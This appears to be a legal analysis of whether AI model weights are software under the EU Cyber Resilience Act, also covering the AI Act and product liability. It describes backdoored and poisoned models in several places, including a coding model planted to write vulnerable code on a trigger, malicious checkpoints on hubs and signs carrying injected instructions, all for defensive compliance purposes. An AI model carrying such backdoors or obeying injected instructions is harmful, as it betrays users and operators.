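Another argument compares weights with interpreted programs. A Python program does nothing until an interpreter reads it, and the Commission's draft counts interpreted code as software, so needing a loader is a poor reason to exclude weights. A stronger version of the argument treats the architecture code as an interpreter and the weights as the program it runs. This version works only if software is judged by what a file achieves rather than by whether it contains instructions. Each line of a Python program is an instruction to the interpreter, while a weight only supplies a number for a multiplication that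 the architecture code would perform anyway.

The best argument for treating weights as software comes from the regulation's purpose. EU courts interpret legislation in the light of its context and aims as well as its words. Under recital 8 of the CRA, requirements should be "technology-neutral", and according to recital 9, even less critical software can give attackers a way into a larger system. Weights can do this too. An attacker could train a coding model to write programs with a particular security hole whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. A conventional code generator that did the same thing would plainly be software. A regulation that covered that generator but not the trained model would be hard to call technology-neutral.

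However, a law's purpose can help a court choose between meanings that the words allow, and it is doubtful that "computer code" can be read to include weights. Excluding bare weights would also undermine the regulation's purpose only for weights that users obtain separately, because a company that sells a product with weights built in must still secure that product.

Some law firms read the definition broadly. BCLP writes that every piece of code that "enables orders to be given to a computer" is software under the CRA. This covers unfinished or unusual kinds of code, but a supplier of weights would dispute that weights are code at all. BCLP was also discussing open-source software in general, not models.

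In an article about AI in products, CMS writes that a business is a manufacturer if it integrates a model into its own product and sells that product under its own name. It adds that it makes little difference whether the business uses a commercial API or a public open-source model. CMS also writes that manufacturers must take care with third-party components, and it seems to count models among them. It does not discuss whether weights are code, but that question doesn't affect its example because the finished product is covered either way. Neither firm's article helps much with a weights file that a developer supplies on its own.

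### Who could settle the question

On the present wording, a bare tensor file is more likely to be data than software, because the argument from instructions relies on the words of the definition and a court would have to stretch them to accept the argument from purpose. The question is still fairly close. The regulation does not define "computer code", the Commission hedged its own explanation, and judges may be reluctant to leave a widely used and potentially dangerous kind of file outside a security law.

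No court or market surveillance authority is known to have ruled on whether weights are software under the Act. Most of a manufacturer's duties begin only in December 2027, so there has been little occasion for a dispute. One would probably start when a national authority asked a developer for the technical documentation for its weights and the developer replied that the weights were not a product under the Act. A national court could then refer the matter to the Court of Justice.

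The Commission could act sooner by amending its guidance, although that would not bind the Court. Orrick reports that the Commission adopted the guidance on 27 July 2026, but cyberresilienceact.eu describes it as approved in draft, with formal adoption to follow once all the language versions exist. cyberresilienceact.eu expects the content to stay the same.

Developers may not be able to wait for a ruling, because the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since September. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one (Jones Day, 2026). A developer that sells bare weights should therefore decide in advance whether it considers itself a manufacturer, since a day is too short to get a legal opinion.

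A developer can sensibly assess the risks of its weights and fix flaws in them as a precaution, whether or not the CRA requires it. But putting the CE marking on a weights file could break EU law if the file turned out to be data rather than software. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which contains the EU's general rules on the marking, allows it only on products for which EU legislation provides it.

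### Software supplied and software accessed

Even if weights are software, the CRA normally covers them only when users receive them to run on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the final guidance, the CRA covers a phone app that someone downloads and installs, but not a web application that people use only through a browser, unless the web application supports the functionality of a product.

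The Commission's March draft mentioned remote access alongside downloads as a way of making software available, which might have suggested that a company offering a chatbot on its website was supplying copies of it. Orrick's account of the same rule in the final text mentions downloads and distribution but not remote access. DLA Piper (2026) had already written in February that services running purely in the cloud were generally excluded from the regulation unless a product needed them for its core functionality.

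Two customers can use identical weights under different rules, depending on whether the developer supplies the weights or only remote access to the model. For example, a hospital might buy a model for summarising patients' notes and install the weights on its own servers, while a clinic uses the same model through the developer's website. The developer has supplied the weights to the hospital, so the CRA applies if weights are software. The clinic has received no product, so in its case it doesn't matter whether weights are software. The developer may still have security duties towards the clinic under Directive (EU) 2022/2555, which recital 12 of the CRA mentions as the law for cloud services.

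Weights that the hospital installs on a server rented from a cloud company are probably still on the user's side, because the hospital obtained the file and decides how to run it. If the CRA's scope depended on who physically held the machine, a company could take ordinary business software out of scope just by moving it to a rented server.

Models that run inside a web browser are harder to classify. Some websites send a small set of weights to the visitor's computer, which then does the calculations. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the CRA covers browser extensions and apps that use web technology but come packaged for local installation, but not ordinary websites or progressive web apps (websites that behave like installed apps), unless they support a product's functionality. On that approach, a website with a small model would normally stay outside the CRA even though the weights reach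 the user's device. Packaging for installation therefore seems to matter as well as where the software runs. cyberresilienceact.eu's summary of the rule, "Where software runs decides it", is too simple, because ordinary websites also run scripts on their visitors' computers.

### The test applied to the five forms

The results below assume that the supplier acts commercially in the EU and that people will use the model on a connected device. Most are inferences from the definitions and the guidance, since neither names these forms.

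| Form | Does the CRA cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tensor file | Unsettled, probably not | It contains numbers and labels but no instructions, so it is software only if "computer code" includes weights |
| Executable checkpoint | Probably | It contains instructions that an interpreter carries out when someone opens the file |
| Packaged model file | Unsettled, depends on the contents | A prompt template with conditions or loops resembles source code, while plain settings and text do not |
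| Product with the model built in | Yes | The app or device is a product, and the manufacturer has to secure all of it |
| Remote access through an API | Not on its own | The user never receives the weights, though the CRA can cover remote processing that a product needs |

An executable checkpoint's classification does not depend on whether it contains malicious code. A pickle file is a series of simple instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python's own tools carry out in order. Even a harmless checkpoint in this format contains such instructions. Like most machine code, which compilers produce, they are not written by hand in a programming language.

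Developers can convert a checkpoint to a bare tensor file in a few minutes without changing the weights. This removes the instructions from the file and may also end the developer's duties under the CRA. That possibility creates a mostly good incentive to use a format that can't run hidden code when opened. But a backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion, and the regulation might not cover the new file.

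A packaged model file raises a different difficulty because it may contain code as well as weights. Its prompt template may be a plain sentence or a short script that, for example, adds certain text only if the user has attached a document. The program that runs the model interprets the script, so the script is source code in the Commission's sense. It is less clear whether twenty lines of script make 14 gigabytes of weights software. An app that contains icons is still software because people use it for what its code does, but people download a packaged model for its weights. An authority could treat only the template as software, but it would be strange to require a declaration of conformity for the template and ignore the rest of the file.

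Many releases that appear to be only weights also include code. If a developer sells weights packaged with the architecture code and a loader, the package is a software product that can't work without the weights, and the developer would find it hard to argue that its duties stopped at the code. Whether weights are software by themselves becomes a separate question only when the user has to get the code from someone else.

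### Weights inside a product and weights on their own

Whether weights are software matters least when they are part of a finished product. If a company sells a translation app with a built-in model, the app is software and the company is its manufacturer. An inspector who finds that anyone on the same network can replace the model does not have to decide whether its weights are a program, data or configuration, because Annex I requires products to protect all three.

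A company can't make model weights a separate product by delivering them later. The European Commission's March draft gives the example of a network printer whose buyers download the drivers from the maker's website. The printer and drivers are one product because the printer can't work without them. Under the Commission's test, software is part of a product if the product needs it for its intended functions, regardless of when or how it is delivered. A translation app and the weights it downloads when first opened should also count as one product, even if the weights are, strictly speaking, data.

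The classification still has some effect inside a product because it determines whether weights count as a "component". Recital 34 tells manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate components from other suppliers. They might check for a CE marking, look at the history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run additional tests. If weights are not software, they are not a component, and this duty does not literally extend to them. In practice, a manufacturer would have trouble relying on that because it has to assess the risks of the whole product. A risk assessment of a translation app would be incomplete if it ignored the origin of the model that does the translating.

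Optional extras fall between the two situations. Orrick reports that modules of a product each become a standalone product if they have distinct functions and the manufacturer offers them for separate purchase, licensing or subscription. Suppose the translation company also sells a set of weights for medical texts. If weights are software, the medical set could be a second product that needs its own risk assessment and declaration of conformity. If they are data, the set is more like a dictionary that the customer adds to the app, and only the app needs those documents.

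Whether weights are software matters most when a developer sells only a tensor file. If the file is software, a company that builds the weights into its own app can ask whether the file has a CE marking and can expect the developer to fix security flaws throughout the support period. If the file is data, the company has to deal with the model's flaws itself.

A customer that uses the file without building a product from it is in a weaker position. An engineering firm might buy the weights, run them with a free loader and use the model only for its own designs. The firm is not a manufacturer, because it places nothing on the market, and the loader's developers did not supply the weights. If the weights are data, nobody has duties under the CRA for a backdoor in them. The firm would have to rely on other laws or its contract with the weights' developer, so it should ask for that contract to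 cover security fixes before it pays.

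## How other laws and codes describe models

Two other EU laws could matter to a customer like the engineering firm. The AI Act refers to models by name, and the new Product Liability Directive defines "component" broadly enough to include weights. A voluntary British code and a European standard based on it also cover models. These texts serve different aims, from preventing theft to compensating the injured, and their terms reflect those aims. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a label from one of them applies under the CRA.

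### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, general-purpose AI models, but it never defines "AI model". Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on the act, uses the term without explaining it. The definition describes "an AI model" that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems.

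Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because a developer must first add other components, such as a user interface. A chatbot's weights and architecture would therefore be a model, and the chatbot people type into would be a system.

The recital also lists ways to place a general-purpose model on the market, including software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. A company that offers its model only through an API has therefore placed a model on the market under the AI Act, although it normally has not supplied a product under the CRA. The difference is reasonable because the CRA is mainly about the security of things that users run themselves, while the AI Act is also about what a model can do, which does not depend on whose computer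 runs it.

Recital 102 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, treats weights as one part of a model. It refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights", and lists information about the architecture separately. "Parameter" has its usual machine-learning meaning here, a number that a model learns. This meaning fits weights better than the term "configuration parameters" in NIST's guidance does.

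### "Software and data, including models"

Two recitals on open-source AI come closest to classifying models. Recital 102 begins "Software and data, including models", and recital 103, in the European Commission's online edition, describes open-source AI components as covering "the software and data, including models and general-purpose AI models", along with tools, services and processes.

The phrase could mean that models are software, data, or a mixture of both. The last reading is the most natural, because "including models" follows the whole expression "software and data", and because many released models contain both code and numbers. But it does not settle whether the weights are software or data. If the architecture code is the software, the weights are presumably the data, which slightly supports the view that a bare tensor file is not software under the CRA.

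EU legislators adopted the CRA four months after the AI Act. Recital 17 of the CRA also refers to openly shared "software and data", but it does not mention models, as the AI Act does. A developer could argue that legislators left models out on purpose, having just named them in another law, but the omission is weak evidence of this because recital 17 introduces the CRA's rules on open-source software, and its drafters had no particular reason to discuss models there.

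The CRA uses the word "component" more narrowly than the AI Act, limiting it to software and hardware. Recitals 97 and 103 of the AI Act therefore don't show that the CRA covers models, even though they treat models as components and the CRA covers components that a company sells separately.

The AI Act is inconsistent about whether a model is a component. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 25(4) of the act, which covers written agreements between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers. The new text lists "AI model" beside tools, services, components and processes, which suggests that a model is none of these. The next sentence exempts suppliers of open-source "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models". That exception would be unnecessary unless a general-purpose model could be one of the four.

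The drafters probably cared more about getting model suppliers to sign these agreements than about where models belong in the list. The amendment helps a company that buys bare weights to build a high-risk system, however the weights are classified, because the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help it will give. This applies even if the supplier is not a manufacturer under the CRA.

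### Attacks on high-risk systems

High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, such systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) requires measures, "where appropriate", against several attacks that conventional security guidance rarely covers:

- Data poisoning is manipulation of the training data. Someone might add hundreds of invented hiring decisions that favour graduates of one college.
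- Model poisoning is manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A company might download a language model and fine-tune it on old applications, unaware that the model already has a backdoor.
- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model err. An applicant might hide white text in a CV to raise its score.
- Confidentiality attacks try to extract information, such as personal details that the model has memorised from earlier applications.

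The paragraph ends with "model flaws", which it does not explain.

Downloaded weights are clearly "pre-trained components" under the definition of model poisoning, whether or not they count as software. But the definition covers only components "used in training", which includes a downloaded model that a company fine-tunes but not one that it runs unchanged. The definition also does not cover an intruder's edits to the finished weights on the company's server.

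Other parts of Article 15(5) reduce this gap. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, which describes the intruder well. A backdoor in weights that the company runs unchanged could count as a model flaw. The gap therefore matters more to someone who copies only the definition of model poisoning into a contract than to someone who applies the whole paragraph.

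*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that both of these requirements call for resilience against disruptions to performance. If that is right, an inspector can check whether the program still ranks applicants properly under attack without deciding whether its weights are code or data.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Booth and colleagues worried about similar "closed loops", but their concern was manipulation, whereas this rule applies even if nobody intends harm. An applicant-ranking program that learns from hiring decisions it has influenced could become steadily more biased without an attacker.

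All these duties apply to systems. A weights file alone is a model, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a developer that supplies nothing else. The company that turns the file into an applicant-ranking program has to deal with the attacks, and may need the developer's help.

### Protecting powerful models from theft

Under the AI Act, the provider of a bare weights file has its own security duty if the file contains a general-purpose model with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(d), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

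According to recital 114, this duty applies whether the provider supplies the model by itself or as part of a system or product. By contrast, whether the CRA applies at all may depend on whether the weights are separate or built in.

Article 55 doesn't mention weights, but recital 115 suggests protecting these models by "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". This wording separates weights from algorithms and data sets, much as NIST's guidance gives weights their own task. The separation is weak evidence of a legal theory, because the list also includes servers and simply covers things a company should secure. A recital can't create a duty by itself, but a provider that left its weights unguarded could hardly claim to have protected the model adequately, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run it.

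The recital mainly covers accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft, although it also mentions people getting around a model's safety measures. These risks are mostly different from those the CRA addresses. A developer could keep its weights secret until release and then sell a model with a backdoor in it. Conversely, the theft of a well-made model may greatly alarm its developer, but it doesn't make the copies customers already have any less secure.

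Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts, to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as adequate for this purpose. The code's Safety and Security chapter also covers physical security and insider risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Commitment 6, reproduced on cop-reader.pages.dev, repeats the act's phrase about adequate protection and applies it to "the entire model lifecycle".

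Commitment 6 requires a signatory to keep up its security measures only until it makes the model's parameters publicly available for download or securely deletes them. Models that are less capable than one whose parameters are already public are exempt. These rules suggest that the aim is to prevent theft, and they are reasonable for that aim, because nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download. But people who download a published model still need to know that nobody has tampered with their copy, and the commitment does not help them with that.

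### Products that fall under both acts

Suppose an employer buys the applicant-ranking program and installs it on its own computers. The program is a high-risk system under the AI Act and a product with digital elements under the CRA, so its manufacturer has to meet cybersecurity requirements in both. Article 12 of the CRA reduces the duplication. Under Article 12(1), the program is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 if three conditions hold:

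1. The program meets the CRA's product requirements, in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities, in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Accuracy and robustness are not part of this arrangement, so the manufacturer still has to demonstrate them under the AI Act.

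The third condition matters most for weights. Annex I is worded in general terms and does not mention poisoned models, so a manufacturer that applied it as it would to ordinary software might never check where the weights came from. It could not then show that it had reached the level Article 15 requires, which includes measures against model poisoning.

Under Recital 51 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the manufacturer's risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including through AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The recital does not name model poisoning, but "such as" shows that the list is incomplete. The manufacturer of a high-risk product therefore has to consider attacks through acquired weights, even if weights are not a "component" under the CRA.

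The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both sets of requirements. But if the CRA classes the product as important or critical and the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess it alone, the CRA's own procedure still applies to cybersecurity. Otherwise a company could avoid an outside assessment of, say, a biometric door reader by adding an AI function that made it high-risk.

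The Digital Omnibus copied the rule in Article 12 of the CRA into the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to recital 19 of the Omnibus, the aim was to make the connection between the two laws more visible without changing it. The new paragraph helps people who read only the AI Act, but it gives manufacturers no new rights. The AI Act's high-risk duties for applicant-ranking software begin nine days before the CRA's main duties.

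Article 12 of the CRA doesn't help a developer that sells only weights, because it applies to high-risk AI systems and a model alone is not a system. It also creates no presumption that a company that complies with the CRA has met Article 55 of the AI Act, or the reverse. If weights turn out to be software, a company that sells a systemic-risk model as a download would therefore have to comply with each separately. The extra work might still be worthwhile, because Article 55 mainly covers the company's own copy of the weights, while the CRA covers the copies it sells.

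### The Commission's planned guidance on the two acts

The Commission is preparing guidance on how the acts fit together. In October 2025, *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had brought together its CRA expert group and national AI authorities for this purpose. By December, the participants had a first list of questions, including ones about scope, definitions, overlapping duties, conformity assessment and reporting, according to *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

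The European Commission presented draft questions and answers on 20 May and took written comments until 3 June, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). As of June, it was "tentatively" working towards adoption by the end of 2026. No published version is known as of 5 December.

The guidance will probably not classify weights. The minutes give an incomplete list of its topics, which includes security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting but not definitions. The Commission also said it was working from questions sent in by companies and other interested parties, so weights may appear only if someone asked about them. An answer would have some influence on national authorities even in this informal format. The Commission told the group that its guidance documents and FAQs have, in principle, equal authority.

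### Liability for harm

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was at fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Each member state implements it through national law.

The EU directive defines a product as any movable item, expressly including software, electricity, raw materials and "digital manufacturing files". Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example of software and counts software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The directive therefore covers some cases that the CRA does not. If a clinic uses a developer's model through a website and a defect in the model injures a patient, the developer may have to pay compensation even though it never supplied the clinic with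 a copy.

Information is not a product, however. The same recital excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, and also "mere source code".

A phone app that identifies mushrooms might label a death cap as edible, and a user might eat it and fall ill. The user can claim compensation under the directive if the app was defective, because software is a product. The directive would not apply if the user had relied on the same mistake in an e-book, because the mistake would be information.

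If the user had downloaded only the weights and run them with a free loader, whether the directive applied would depend on how a court classified the weights. They are not an AI system if that term means the same as in the AI Act. Like an e-book, they contain no executable instructions, but nobody reads weights or directly follows advice in them. The harm comes from running them, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

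Because the liability directive excludes source code, comparisons with the CRA are risky. The Commission counts source code as software under the CRA, so a lawyer who wants the CRA to cover weights might compare them with a Python program. In a claim under the liability directive, the same comparison could help the developer escape liability. It is not a very good comparison there, though, because the directive excludes source code as information, whereas weights are of little use to a reader and become useful when a computer runs the model.

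Digital manufacturing files are a better comparison for weights. These files are templates that let a machine produce a physical object, such as a 3D-printed bicycle part. Weights do not fit the definition because they are not a template for any particular object, but legislators evidently accepted that a file can be a product because of what it makes a machine do. However, legislators also named manufacturing files separately instead of relying on the word "software", so a developer could argue that they would have named weights too if they had wanted to include them.

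On balance, weights that a company sells ready to run are more likely to count as software under this directive than under the CRA. The directive does not limit software to "computer code", and the reasons for excluding information apply poorly to a file that people run. No court is known to have decided the question.

The uncertainty mostly disappears once a manufacturer builds the weights into a product. A component under the directive can be any item, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, notes that it may be tangible or intangible. The weights inside the mushroom app are therefore a component even if they are data. If they are defective, the company that made them can be liable alongside the maker of the app. The CRA has no equivalent rule for data.

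A model that stays on a server can also be part of a product. The directive defines a "related service" as a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the mushroom app sends each photograph to a remote model, the service provided by that model would be a related service.

The engineering firm with the backdoored weights can't use the directive to recover its own losses, because the directive compensates only natural persons (individual people). The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, as the IAPP chart shows.

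### The British code and ETSI's standard

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification on it, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal.

Both documents treat models and training data as assets, a broad security term for anything of value that an organisation needs to protect. Organisations should keep an inventory of these assets, control their versions and protect them, and they should dispose of retired models as securely as they would sensitive data. They can do all this without deciding whether a weights file is software.

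The code also uses "component" to mean a part of a model, such as its weights. It says developers who share "model components" should publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can verify them. In recital 97 of the AI Act, by contrast, the component is the model itself. A contract that takes the word from one text and its meaning from another could easily leave out the weights.

Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, it creates no presumption of conformity with the CRA unless the Commission cites it for that purpose.

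### Labels and their purposes

The labels vary largely because each text protects different people from different things:

| Text | Label for weights or models | Purpose that explains the label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 97 | A model is a component of an AI system but not a system | To separate the duties of model developers from those of system providers |
| AI Act, recitals 102 and 103 | Models are among "software and data"; weights are parameters | To describe what developers share when they release open-source AI |
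| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Acquired models are "pre-trained components used in training" | To keep high-risk systems working properly under attack |
| AI Act, Article 55 and recital 115 | Weights are something to secure, beside algorithms and data sets | To prevent leaks, theft and misuse of powerful models |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Weights are model parameters, which need protection until publication or deletion | To give providers a practical way to meet Article 55 |
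| Product Liability Directive | Built-in weights are a component; separate weights are unsettled | To compensate people for harm, whichever part of a product caused it |
| British code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Models are assets | To help organisations keep track of everything they need to protect |

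## Who is responsible when weights are embedded, fine-tuned or served remotely

Several companies may handle a model before it reaches a user, and the CRA places most duties on whichever of them markets a product under its own name. Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a model that describes images. A tuning firm fine-tunes it, training it further on footage of building entrances, and sells the result to a camera maker. The camera maker builds it into a security camera that warns owners about strangers at the door, and sells the camera in the EU.

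### The lab, the tuning firm and the camera maker

Article 3(13) of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A company that sells a camera under its own name is therefore responsible for the whole camera, including an embedded model it did not train. Under recital 34, its duty to handle vulnerabilities extends to every component in the camera.

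According to the European Commission's March draft, a company that integrates an open-source component does not become responsible for that component's own compliance, even if it contributes code to it. For example, if a camera maker embeds open-source weights that have a backdoor, it has to deal with the backdoor in its own cameras, but not in a competitor's doorbell.

The tuning firm's obligations depend on whether weights are software. If they are, the firm is the manufacturer of the tuned weights, because it developed them and sells them under its own name. Annex II would then require it to give the camera maker the information needed to make the camera comply. If weights are data, the camera maker has to obtain that information by contract. Even if weights are software, the tuning firm would not be a manufacturer if it worked to order and only the camera maker put its name on the result.

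A lab has the fewest duties if it gives its weights away. Recital 18 treats an open-source component as supplied commercially only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. If the release counts as open-source software, a lab that publishes weights without making money from them is therefore not a manufacturer, though it may have the lighter duties of a steward. A model hub, a website where developers share models, does not become a supplier just by hosting the file (recital 20).

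| Company | If weights are software | If weights are data |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that publishes open-source weights and earns nothing from them | Not a manufacturer, possibly a steward | No CRA duties for the weights |
| Lab that sells its weights | Manufacturer of the weights | No CRA duties for the weights |
| Tuning firm that sells tuned weights under its own name | Manufacturer of the tuned weights | No CRA duties for the weights |
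| Camera maker | Manufacturer of the camera, including the model | The same |

Under Article 21, an importer or distributor that sells the camera under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. A supermarket that puts its logo on another company's camera therefore needs to know where the model came from.

### Checking a model that nobody can read

Article 13(5) requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence so that third-party components "do not compromise the cybersecurity" of the product. This covers free open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. Even if weights are data, the camera maker needs much the same checks, because its risk assessment has to cover the model anyway.

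Recital 34 suggests checks designed for ordinary components, and most suit models poorly. The lab's free weights will have no CE marking, and the tuning firm can't properly apply one if its weights count as data. A history of security updates reveals little if the developer releases new models instead of repairing old ones. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in programs. Additional security tests, the recital's remaining suggestion, therefore matter most.

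The CRA does not prescribe a procedure for models, but a careful camera maker could make four checks:

- Source: find out who trained the original model and who changed it, and compare the file's hash with one from the developer.
- Version: record the exact release and keep a copy. A developer can replace a file on a hub without changing the model's name, and the camera maker's earlier tests would not cover the new file.
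- Scan: look for executable code in the download before opening it, on a computer with no access to company systems.
- Behavioural test: run the model on ordinary footage and on inputs that an attacker might choose, such as people with covered faces or signs with instructions written on them.

The behavioural test is the only one of the four that can reveal a backdoor the developer itself put into the weights, and it can easily miss one. If the backdoor responds to a pattern that appears in one image in a million, a test on 10,000 random images has about a 1 per cent chance of including that pattern. Testers can improve their odds by choosing suspicious images, but they can't try every pattern.

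The camera maker can't simply accept whatever risk remains. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary of the final guidance, cost, commercial strategy and a company's own risk tolerance are not enough to show that it has dealt with a risk adequately. Orrick adds that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design or purpose if the available measures are insufficient.

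When nobody can inspect a model, changing the product's design is often more useful than testing the model further. The camera maker could let the model send alerts but not unlock the door, and it could keep a simple motion sensor that triggers recording without the model. A backdoor could still suppress the description of a visitor, but it could not let the visitor in or stop the camera from recording.

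### Malicious files on model hubs

The case for scanning rests partly on malicious models already found on hubs. CMS reports that, on one of the largest hubs, security researchers found around 100 models that run malicious code when loaded, giving an attacker remote access to the computer. It also reports that the hub's scanning partner recorded around 350,000 "unsafe or suspicious" findings.

These figures can't be combined. The first counts models that researchers identified as malicious, so it leaves out any they missed. The second counts findings, and one model can produce several. It also includes files that look suspicious but may be harmless. CMS does not name the hub or the researchers and gives no total number of models, so neither figure shows how likely a given download is to be malicious.

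The 100 models still justify scanning, because it takes little effort and a single bad file could give an attacker access to the camera maker's software development computers. However, the count covers only code that runs when a model is loaded, so it doesn't show how many models have backdoors in their weights.

### Whether fine-tuning creates a new product

A company can also become a manufacturer by changing a product already on the market. CMS considers fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification, which would give the company that did it a manufacturer's duties. The CRA has no rule about fine-tuning. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) points out that the regulation mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the AI Act and never uses the term "machine learning". The general test for substantial modification, based on compliance and intended purpose, therefore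 applies.

The duties of the camera maker and the tuning firm do not depend on this test. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance, a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted the components. The camera maker therefore has the same duties whether or not it fine-tuned the model. If weights are products, the tuning firm also sells a product of its own. Its fine-tuning may also fall outside Article 3(30), which covers only changes made after a product is placed on the market, because a lab that gives its weights away may never have placed them on the market.

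CMS's claim matters more for finished products. Suppose an installer buys the cameras, fine-tunes the model inside them to recognise forklift trucks, and sells them to warehouses. The cameras were already on the market, so the installer's duties depend on whether the fine-tuning is a substantial change.

According to SCHUTZWERK, the answer depends on a change's effect, not on the version number or the amount of code involved. The Commission's draft suggests asking whether an update opens new routes for an attack, allows new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The manufacturer then compares the answers with the original risk assessment. Three versions of the installer's work would probably have different results:

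- The camera learns to recognise forklifts, and the camera maker's risk assessment already covered new types of object. This is probably not substantial. In a similar example from the Commission, a messaging app gains group chats that its maker had assessed in advance.
- The camera learns to recognise staff and open a gate for them. This is probably substantial, because a device for watching has become one that controls access. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a dashboard that first only displays data from machines and later controls them.
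- The camera learns to read delivery labels. This looks minor, but someone could now hold up a sign with text that the model treats as an instruction. If nobody assessed that risk, the change may well be substantial. The Commission says the same of a "remember me" login feature that creates an unassessed risk of stolen credentials.

All three involve fine-tuning, so the technique alone is a poor guide to the legal result. CMS gives no reasons for its claim, but there are two good ones. First, an outsider such as the installer usually hasn't seen the original risk assessment, and the camera maker is unlikely to have foreseen the installer's plans. Second, fine-tuning can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. These are reasons to assess every fine-tuned product before selling it, but "strong indicator" goes further than the guidance.

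A warehouse owner that fine-tunes cameras for its own use does not become a manufacturer, because Article 22 applies only to someone who also makes the modified product available on the market.

### How much of the product a modifier answers for

Under Article 22(2), a company that substantially modifies a product has a manufacturer's duties only for the part affected, unless the change affects the cybersecurity of the whole product. Article 21, which covers importers and distributors, has no such limit. Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance seems to apply the limit to importers and distributors too, but the regulation's wording makes this less certain for a distributor than for an installer who is neither an importer nor a distributor.

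The limit is difficult to apply to a model. A programmer who replaces a camera's login page can usually show which other parts of the code use it. But fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, and a model fine-tuned to recognise forklifts may become worse at noticing people. The installer should therefore treat at least the whole model as affected. If the model also controls a gate, the change probably affects the security of the whole product.

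The Commission's draft allows a modifier to reuse old tests and documents for anything the change does not affect, but the modifier has to show what is unaffected. The installer could probably reuse the camera maker's tests of the network connection, but not safely reuse tests of how the old model responded to attacks, because the new weights may respond differently.

### Retraining only to fix a security flaw

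The camera maker might discover that the model misses anyone wearing a certain printed pattern, retrain it until the pattern no longer works, and send the new weights to every camera. Under Recital 39, a security update designed to reduce risk is not a substantial modification if it leaves the intended purpose unchanged. The retrained model still warns owners about strangers, so the update would normally not be a substantial modification.

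The recital says this usually covers "minor adjustments of the source code", whereas retraining may change billions of numbers. That difference should not matter, because the test in the guidance is a change's effect on risk, not its size. The recital also allows a fix to alter a product's functions or performance if its sole purpose is to reduce risk. The update could therefore remain an ordinary fix even if the new model were slightly slower to recognise dogs.

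Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by materially altering data flows. The Commission's draft gives the example of a program that encrypts files on the user's device. If its maker fixes a flaw by sending all files to a remote service for encryption, the Commission treats the change as a substantial modification. The same would apply to the camera maker if it removed the faulty model from its cameras and sent all footage to a server instead.

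Adding new features to the same update would also change the analysis. Recital 39 treats a feature the same way whether it arrives separately or with a security fix. Makers are often tempted to combine the two when updating models, because the easiest way to remove a flaw may be to switch to a newer model that can also do more. The camera maker should then assess the new abilities as it would any other feature.

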